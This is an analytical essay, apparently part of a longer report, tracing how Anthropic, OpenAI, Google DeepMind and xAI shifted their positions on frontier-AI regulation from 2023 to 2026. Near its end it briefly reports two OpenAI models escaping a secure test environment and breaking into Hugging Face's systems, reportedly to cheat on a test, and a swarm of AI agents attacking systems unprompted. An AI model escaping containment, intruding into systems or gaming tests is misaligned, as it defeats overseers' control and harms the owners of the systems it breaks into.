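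In early September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. Writing in a personal capacity, they warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and said that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. The signatories were a small, self-selected part of the workforce, but some of them worked on the tests the bill required, so their view of what was feasible deserves some weight against their employers' warnings.

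### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day. The Senate vote was 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill a month later. He objected mainly to how it selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not it made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

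The first objection is an argument for covering more models, which is hard to reconcile with a decision to cover none. The second applies more to everyday uses of AI than to the catastrophes Wiener had in mind, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever its owner deploys it.

Newsom did not accept OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Newsom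 then convened an expert group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or make it workable?

Critics pointed out that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the early July version "a strong framework for effective oversight", and that six weeks later Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate, had persuaded the legislature to abolish the regulator and remove most fines that could be imposed before harm occurred. Even after these changes, Anthropic did not ask the governor to sign the bill. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* complained that the bill had come out of committee with "a little less teeth". Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, likewise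 reported that the state would have less power to hold AI companies to account.

Wiener told Zeff that the amendments were "very reasonable" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. He also said he had not conceded every point (Fortune, 2024). The text supports this, since the legislature refused Anthropic's requests on whistleblowers, cloud customers and incident reports, and made the audits start sooner. The amendments also led to the August letter, in which Anthropic, a frontier developer, told the governor that it could accept the law. The letter helped the bill's supporters when other companies were calling the bill unworkable, and Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted it against OpenAI.

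It is harder to show that the amendments won over anyone else. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published on 19 August, members of Congress acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. Four days later, a coalition of business groups maintained its opposition in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association. The coalition wrote that the amendments had touched on a few matters, such as perjury, but left the vast majority of its core concerns unaddressed, including liability. On liability, the coalition wanted the opposite of Anthropic, which had made it the centre of its proposal. OpenAI declared its opposition after the committee amended the bill.

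The amendments also did not address Newsom's stated objection to the bill, which was that it regulated models by size. Anthropic had not asked to change that principle, though it wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold so that the law would cover fewer models. If Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones, he would probably have vetoed the July version too, and the concessions made no difference to whether the bill became law. But they had a lasting effect on what counted as a moderate bill. By the end of August 2024, the legislature, the bill's author and the safety-founded company most sympathetic to it had all accepted that the state should rarely fine a developer for poor precautions before something went wrong.

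## Which rules did Anthropic support after SB 1047 was vetoed?

For about twenty months after Newsom's veto, Anthropic supported transparency laws, which let developers decide what their safety plans contain. In June 2026 it began asking for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block the release of dangerous models. By the end of November, Amodei also wanted a legally required waiting period before companies use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's requests were weakest in the summer of 2025, and by late 2026 they were stricter than anything it had asked for in 2023.

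### A deadline of April 2026

On 31 October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months. It said the window for preventing the risks was "closing fast".

Anthropic's evidence was how fast models were improving. On SWE-bench, a test of real coding problems, its models had gone from solving about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. On the hardest section of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the best score had risen from 38.8 percent in November 2023 to 77.3 percent in September 2024, close to the 81.2 percent that human experts score. Anthropic thought that a frontier model was still only slightly more helpful for making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon than existing software and the internet, but that the difference was growing fast. A year earlier it had warned of real risks within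 two to three years, and it now believed they were substantially closer.

Anthropic wanted companies to publish plans like its own Responsible Scaling Policy and risk evaluations of each new generation of models, with some way to check that what they published was accurate. It also wanted the law to encourage good plans, because companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". A regulator could name the threats that every plan must address and leave the details to companies, or it could set standards for the plans. In either case, Anthropic wanted the rules to be simple and narrow, so that people would not come to associate preventing catastrophes with pointless paperwork.

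A regulator that sets standards for safety plans would have more power than Anthropic had been willing to give California three months earlier. But Anthropic offered this only as one possibility. It said it was unsure which mechanism was best and wanted a proposal that a critical mass of interested parties could support. Almost any law that did more than compel disclosure would have met its request.

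Anthropic also wrote that it had been positive about SB 1047 overall. This was more favorable than Amodei's letter to the governor, which had not asked him to sign the bill. Anthropic preferred a federal law but wanted state laws as a backstop because it doubted that Congress would act fast enough.

### New York's RAISE Act and the transparency framework

On 12 June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which went further than disclosure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 57 The RAISE Act*, the bill would require frontier developers to publish a safety plan and ban them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban.

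TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Anthropic had taken no official position on the bill. Co-founder Jack Clark, however, criticised it on X. He found some of its key definitions too broad or unclear and thought it "represents a real risk to smaller companies". That risk is hard to see, since the bill was aimed at frontier developers. He also worried that a company whose plan fell short might get no chance to correct it. This concern is more serious, and it matches Anthropic's objection the year before to enforcement before any harm had occurred.

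Unlike some other critics of the bill, Clark did not ask for a veto. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported his remarks alongside a demand for a veto from the trade association CCIA. It also reported that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, claimed the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was calling New York's members of Congress to turn them against the bill. Some AI safety advocates accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill.

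Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Amodei later listed RAISE in *Policy on the AI Exponential* among the transparency laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. The signed law fits that description better than the bill Clark had criticised.

Anthropic published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, on 7 July 2025. It expected governments, companies and academics to need months or years to agree on safety standards and ways of evaluating models. In the meantime, it proposed requiring the largest developers to be open about their precautions. Each would publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assessed major risks. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the suggested cutoffs as roughly $100 million in annual revenue,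 or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

In October, Anthropic had listed government standards for safety plans as one of its options. With nearly half of its eighteen months gone, it warned that "rigid" government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months, as Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reported. That wording does not rule out flexible standards, but for the time being Anthropic was proposing disclosure.

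### SB 53, clause by clause

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's new California bill, on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The bill followed the "trust but verify" approach that Newsom's expert group had recommended. Anthropic praised the bill's disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In December the company added that the law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, let developers decide how to carry out their safety measures.

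In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic described the law it would have supported instead of SB 1047, so the two can be compared.

| Subject | Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish one; the state does not prescribe its contents | Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Very close |
| Honesty | State can act if a company lies about its plan or does not follow it | Fines for false statements about catastrophic risk and for breaking published commitments | Very close |
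| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days | Same |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting lies about the plan or failures to follow it | Also covers specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Broader than requested |
| Liability | Courts weigh the quality of the plan after a catastrophe | No such clause | Missing |
| Regulator | No new agency | No new agency | Same |
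| Coverage | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, with the main duties on large companies | Close |

In 2024 the California legislature insisted on incident reports within 72 hours. A year later, in SB 53, it allowed the fifteen days that Anthropic had wanted. SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before they release a powerful new model, and to send the state confidential summaries about models they use only internally.

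The missing liability clause matters most, because in 2024 the prospect of a court weighing a plan's quality was supposed to make companies write good plans. The invented company with the weak plan, which asks its model only a few dozen questions about biological weapons, could comply with SB 53 by publishing that plan, describing its limited tests truthfully and doing what it had promised. An employee who saw a specific and substantial danger could now go to the authorities with legal protection, which Anthropic's 2024 version would not have given. But the state could not fine the company for having a bad plan. If terrorists then used the model to kill thousands of people, victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, but SB 53 would not direct the court to weigh the plan's quality.

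SB 53 is stricter about dishonest plans than the final text of SB 1047, because California can fine a company for lying or breaking its own commitments before anyone is harmed. But the fines are small, at up to $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 would have exposed the developer of even the cheapest model it covered to a penalty of about $10 million.

### Did SB 53 water down SB 1047?

Critics have called SB 53 a watered-down SB 1047, and much in the two bills' texts supports this. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe and to hire outside auditors every year. SB 53 requires neither. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Because SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies already do, it will not change their behaviour much in the short run.

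Anthropic replied that companies can abandon voluntary practices. It argued that as models became more powerful, competition would give developers increasing reason to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a law would stop them from gaining an advantage by doing so. This is a fair argument for SB 53 over no law, but not for limiting the law to disclosure.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but not how these dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law might therefore have imposed useless duties while missing the main risks. He had seen this happen inside Anthropic. If the company fixed a list of safety requirements in advance, he thought, the least important ones could easily take up 95 percent of its compliance effort. Laws are also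 much harder to revise than company policies. Disclosure would meanwhile produce the evidence lawmakers needed to write better rules.

This is a good argument against putting a list of tests into law in 2024, but a weaker one against audits and liability, which don't require lawmakers to predict the next dangerous ability. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic had presented liability as the flexible alternative to detailed rules. Amodei had also told Newsom that a law that only required companies to publish their plans would not be enough.

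SB 53 is best understood as about half of the law Anthropic wanted. It contains the disclosure rules almost exactly as Anthropic drafted them in 2024, but not the liability that was meant to enforce them. Anthropic could have endorsed the bill and still asked California to restore liability. But when it proposed three improvements in September 2025, it mentioned neither liability nor audits. It asked for a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and power for regulators to update the rules.

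### June 2026: tests and the power to block a release

The eighteen months ended in April 2026, with transparency laws in force in California and enacted in New York, but no comparable federal law. On 10 June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios summarized his main demand in the title of its article, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Amodei said the danger had since become visible. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting autonomously not long after.

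Amodei now wanted governments to regulate frontier models like aircraft. Above a threshold of computing power, a qualified third party would have to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research in ways that would speed up the other three. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

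In July 2023, Dario Amodei told the Senate that models should have to pass a battery of tests before release, but he suggested oversight by NIST, which cannot ban a product. The 2026 proposal brings back the tests and adds an enforcer.

The detailed framework that Anthropic released alongside the essay set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026). The lower threshold would cover more models, but the rules would apply only to developers that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary on Anthropic's website, adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

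The summary proposes milder testing requirements than Amodei's essay. Amodei wanted a third party to test the model. Under the summary's proposal, a developer would hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's own evaluations and risk reports. The summary also allows lawmakers to "begin with a lighter-touch approach" and tighten the rules later. A law based on the summary could therefore be much weaker than the one in the essay.

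Amodei had predicted something like this change. In August 2024 he told Newsom that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense in two to three years. The change came 22 months later, in June 2026, slightly earlier than he had forecast, and he used the same comparison. Because he made the first remark well before the change, it is evidence that Anthropic did not favour light rules simply because they were light. But his forecast assumed that the industry would have worked out its best practices by then, and in June 2026 Anthropic was still calling for help to build up a supply of qualified evaluators. Its request had changed more because the danger had grown than because the science had matured.

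In the essay, Amodei explains in two ways why Anthropic had asked for so little before. In the opening pages he describes a mainly political obstacle, writing that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Later he attributes the choice to a lack of knowledge, writing that Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach at the time. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different things about what Anthropic would have supported in 2024 if lawmakers had been more willing.

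### Illinois and Massachusetts

Amodei counted Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on the California and New York bills. SB 315 adds a requirement that independent auditors examine frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

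A provision that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July is stricter. Outside evaluators would review the catastrophic risks of the leading developers' frontier models at least once every 120 days and publish their findings (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The evaluators would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or to cause $1 billion in property damage. The state could not use the findings to halt development.

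An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires, and the company with the few dozen questions does both. A Massachusetts evaluator would examine the model's dangers independently of those guidelines and would probably tell the public that the company had hardly tested the model, but the company could still release it.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", even though it would have to submit to the same reviews as its rivals. OpenAI instead wanted other states to copy Illinois, and warned that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and putting it back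 together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI.

The provision may never become law. The Senate attached it to an economic development bill, and the House version has no AI rules. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December, with a deadline of 5 January.

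### The waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) went beyond the testing of individual models and argued that companies should slow how quickly they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

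He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they also seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

Amodei also wrote that slowing down made "little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months. Yet he told the Senate that year that strict testing standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. The two statements are compatible, since he was willing to accept delay if testing caused it but did not want delay for its own sake. Still, he sounded much more comfortable with slower progress in 2023 than his later account suggests.

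On 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or began using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also restrain recursive self-improvement and, separately, the speed at which the whole industry advances.

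In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block releases. Now he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use as well, through a defined administrative process. Companies would not need a licence before starting work, but with these powers the government could do most of what Altman's licensing agency would have done.

He suggested that companies slow recursive self-improvement by waiting before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The proposed legal wait was 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment.

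In his second "Pacing the Frontier" essay, Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies should be liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not shield them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage with approval. Amodei was defending existing liability law, whereas in 2024 Anthropic had wanted to add to it.

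Some critics thought the voluntary measures were far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and extremely dangerous systems. In that case, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei had called the wait an experiment and a small first step, but a few weeks earlier ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

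Karpf (2026) had already objected to the September essay on different grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He argued that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and that the industry should not be allowed to police itself. Amodei accepted part of this in November, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

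Lawmakers may soon turn the new principles into clauses, as they did with Anthropic's 2023 requests, and the company would again have to say whether it still agrees. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

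## How did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI change their positions on regulation?

Of the four companies, OpenAI reversed its position most clearly. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could license AI models. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that a government approval process would be "disastrous". OpenAI has since partly reversed again, and by September 2026 it supported compulsory federal testing, though not a government power to block a release. Google's and xAI's positions are harder to classify, because Google's lobbyists and the head of its AI laboratory have asked for different things all along, and Musk has warned about AI for years without saying much about which rules he wants.

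### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

OpenAI lobbied for lighter AI rules in the EU before Altman asked for stricter ones in Washington. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents about the EU's draft AI Act that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The draft placed strict duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

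OpenAI responded that September in a seven-page white paper, arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also wanted developers to be able to make safety updates without waiting for officials to reassess the system.

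The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. Instead it gave the developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the documents can't show whose lobbying worked.

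Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures to politicians but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. That is a fair criticism of the white paper, but it is less clear that OpenAI was contradicting its public position, because it wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified and two months before it released ChatGPT. A company could also consistently oppose Europe's high-risk label and support Altman's licence, because the label depended mainly on how people used a system, while the licence would have depended on how capable a model was.

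In May 2023, the month he testified to the Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU AI Act, but he later said it had no plans to leave.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing by blaming regulation for Europe's weak technology industry. He later asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*).

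Altman said a developer needs computing power, algorithms and data to build the best models. He argued that if rules held American companies back, customers would buy from foreign companies without such rules. He was also nervous about governments setting standards too early, and preferred to let the industry work them out first. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

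His most concrete argument was about delay. He said OpenAI's staff had a running joke about announcing great new features that were "not available in the EU", because models had to go through a long process there first. He expected Europeans to wait months for services that were quite safe.

Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman might have been rejecting only a heavy-handed process. But he did not describe a lighter one he could accept, and he had himself proposed prior approval in 2023. By 2025, prior approval had also lost its support among the senators at the hearing. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he did not think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval.

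Altman supported some regulation. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about evaluations, though only voluntary ones, Altman said that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. He also wanted a single "light touch" federal framework.

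He compared AI with flying, where passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it themselves. The example sat awkwardly with his opposition to prior approval, since the government certifies an aircraft design before airlines can use it. OpenAI's 2023 comment to NTIA had cited air travel as a model for licensing AI.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman did not ask for any regulation. He included one short passage on safety, writing that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly. He spent much more of the statement on the benefits of AI, American leadership, and the data centres, chips and energy the industry needed. In 2023 his spoken answers had been more favourable to regulation than his written ones. In 2025 his spoken answers went further than his written statement both for and against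 regulation, as he conceded that the industry needed rules but attacked prior approval.

In his written statement, Altman said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In 2023 he had said that his licensing scheme was meant for the approach to AGI. By his own reckoning that approach was well under way, so licensing should have become more urgent, which makes his reversal harder to explain.

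### Why did Altman turn against licensing?

Altman explained the change only briefly, telling Schatz that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that regulation would go too far. He pointed to the delays in Europe but did not say what had changed his mind about licensing. He could have foreseen in 2023 that any licence would involve waiting for permission.

The 2023 hearing took place before a subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted regulation. By May 2025 Trump was back in the White House and removing what he saw as barriers to AI innovation. This change may help explain why Altman began attacking the idea of licences, but not why he dropped it, because OpenAI had stopped asking for them before the election. None of the federal bills it was backing in August 2024, three months before the vote, would have created a licence.

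Altman also stressed competition with China and told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time". But when Cruz asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had rattled financial markets that January, Altman called it "not a huge deal".

OpenAI's need for capital had grown much larger. Altman wrote in his statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor, so if one gain takes ten times the resources, three take a thousand times. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI's planned corporate structure would let it raise the capital it needed. An approval process that delayed a release would also delay its revenue,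 which gave OpenAI a stronger financial reason to oppose licensing than it had in 2023, though Altman never gave this as his reason.

Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed at the hearing with Altman's answer to Cruz. Smith said that pre-approval requirements "would really slow innovation". Microsoft had called for licensing highly capable models in 2023, so it, like OpenAI, had retreated from its earlier position. Altman's testimony was also consistent with Saunders and Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint that he called for regulation until a real bill appeared.

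### OpenAI and SB 53

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat frontier developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it had committed to testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models.

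Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name. He argued that no state could match federal testers' access to secret information and national security expertise, and that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, which were unlikely to obey them. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" emerging from about a thousand bills.

The two routes would have bound developers very differently. Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, which the EU can enforce. A federal testing agreement is also voluntary, and Lehane would have let it satisfy California on its own. The invented company with the weak safety plan could have signed one instead of publishing its plan, which SB 53 requires. For companies that took the federal route, OpenAI's proposal would have turned a transparency law into something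 close to a voluntary commitment.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But in September 2026, Lehane listed it among the state laws that OpenAI "has supported" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

By August 2026 OpenAI wanted California to make the law stricter, which Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) called "a surprising 180". The month before, two of its models had escaped from a secure testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both requests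 go beyond disclosure, because the state would tell developers which precautions to take.

OpenAI had admitted that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. A year earlier, Lehane had asked Newsom to spare small companies from rules that large ones could more easily bear. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so Kimura's worry is mostly about the future.

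### Where OpenAI stands on binding tests

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed a plan for federal testing. Congress would first make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent and give it more money, staff and access to classified computing facilities. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. CAISI would examine each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them.

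OpenAI said CAISI's job was "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The plan also included yearly independent audits, security requirements for unreleased models and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI wanted the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks.

This testing rule is less strict than the one Altman and Amodei described in 2023, because a model can fail the tests and still go on sale. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's plan, points out that the deadline makes the rule depend on CAISI's capacity. If the agency were understaffed, it could repeatedly miss the deadline, and companies could still release their models legally. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*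 (2026), was more positive and wrote that the plan "exceeds expectations a lot", though he thought the implementation details mattered greatly.

Altman was lobbying for the same combination in Washington that week. He urged lawmakers to fund more testing at the Commerce Department but reject any requirement for federal approval before release, according to people familiar with his message (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Trump had just signed an executive order that asked companies to submit models for up to 30 days of voluntary government testing. OpenAI wanted to make evaluation compulsory eventually, but Altman still held the objection he had raised in May 2025.

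OpenAI was less willing to let states do the testing. In July, Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, and he warned against "mission creep." This helps explain why OpenAI resisted the Massachusetts proposal.

By September OpenAI had softened this position as well. In his post that month, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that could assess AI risks and one to regulate AI auditors. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, but had reconsidered because AI's capabilities had recently jumped. He also called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, and wanted governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop.

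Lehane did not say who would enforce a standard for stopping development. A government that could enforce one would have much of the power that Altman had called disastrous.

On 15 September he told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. OpenAI had proposed such audits in its June plan, so the new step was supporting a bill that would require them.

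### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis has argued for international oversight of AI since at least 2023. That year he, Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2023 he suggested starting with a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate change for the United Nations, and perhaps later adding a joint research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He was still advocating versions of the research centre and the inspectorate in early 2025.

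Google has lobbied over who should bear the burden of regulation. In Europe, as Perrigo reported, it argued that the AI Act's strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. It opposed a new American regulator in 2023, raised concerns about SB 1047 in 2024 and sided with OpenAI on Massachusetts in 2026.

Hassabis's proposals are logically compatible with Google's lobbying, because someone can want a global inspectorate and still think a particular state law is badly designed. But an international body would place no duties on Google until governments agreed to create it, whereas the laws Google resisted could have applied within a year or two. Hassabis's support for strong oversight has therefore placed little burden on the company so far. Hassabis and Google's policy staff also expressed these different positions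 at the same time, so the difference is not evidence that either changed position between 2023 and 2025.

### xAI

Musk called for AI regulation long before he founded xAI. In 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before something went wrong. In September 2023, after a private meeting between senators and technology executives, he said the industry needed a "referee". His endorsement of SB 1047 in August 2024 was consistent with both remarks and remains his clearest support for a specific rule.

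xAI has since resisted some regulation. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but rejected the rest and called the copyright provisions an overreach. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law would expose trade secrets and violate its right to free speech.

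These few episodes are not enough to show that Musk changed his mind about safety regulation. The lawsuit challenges a duty to publish a summary of training data, which is much lighter than the duties in SB 1047 but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Musk could consistently support rules against catastrophes and oppose rules about data and copyright, and the decision to sign only one chapter of the Code fits that pattern.

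### How far did each company move?

OpenAI's position changed the most between 2023 and 2025. Altman first supported licensing, the strictest option. Two years later he rejected prior approval, and OpenAI asked California to accept a voluntary federal agreement in place of the state's own rules. Anthropic first supported compulsory tests, which are slightly less strict than licensing, and later supported transparency laws. It presented disclosure as a first step, whereas Altman attacked the approval process itself.

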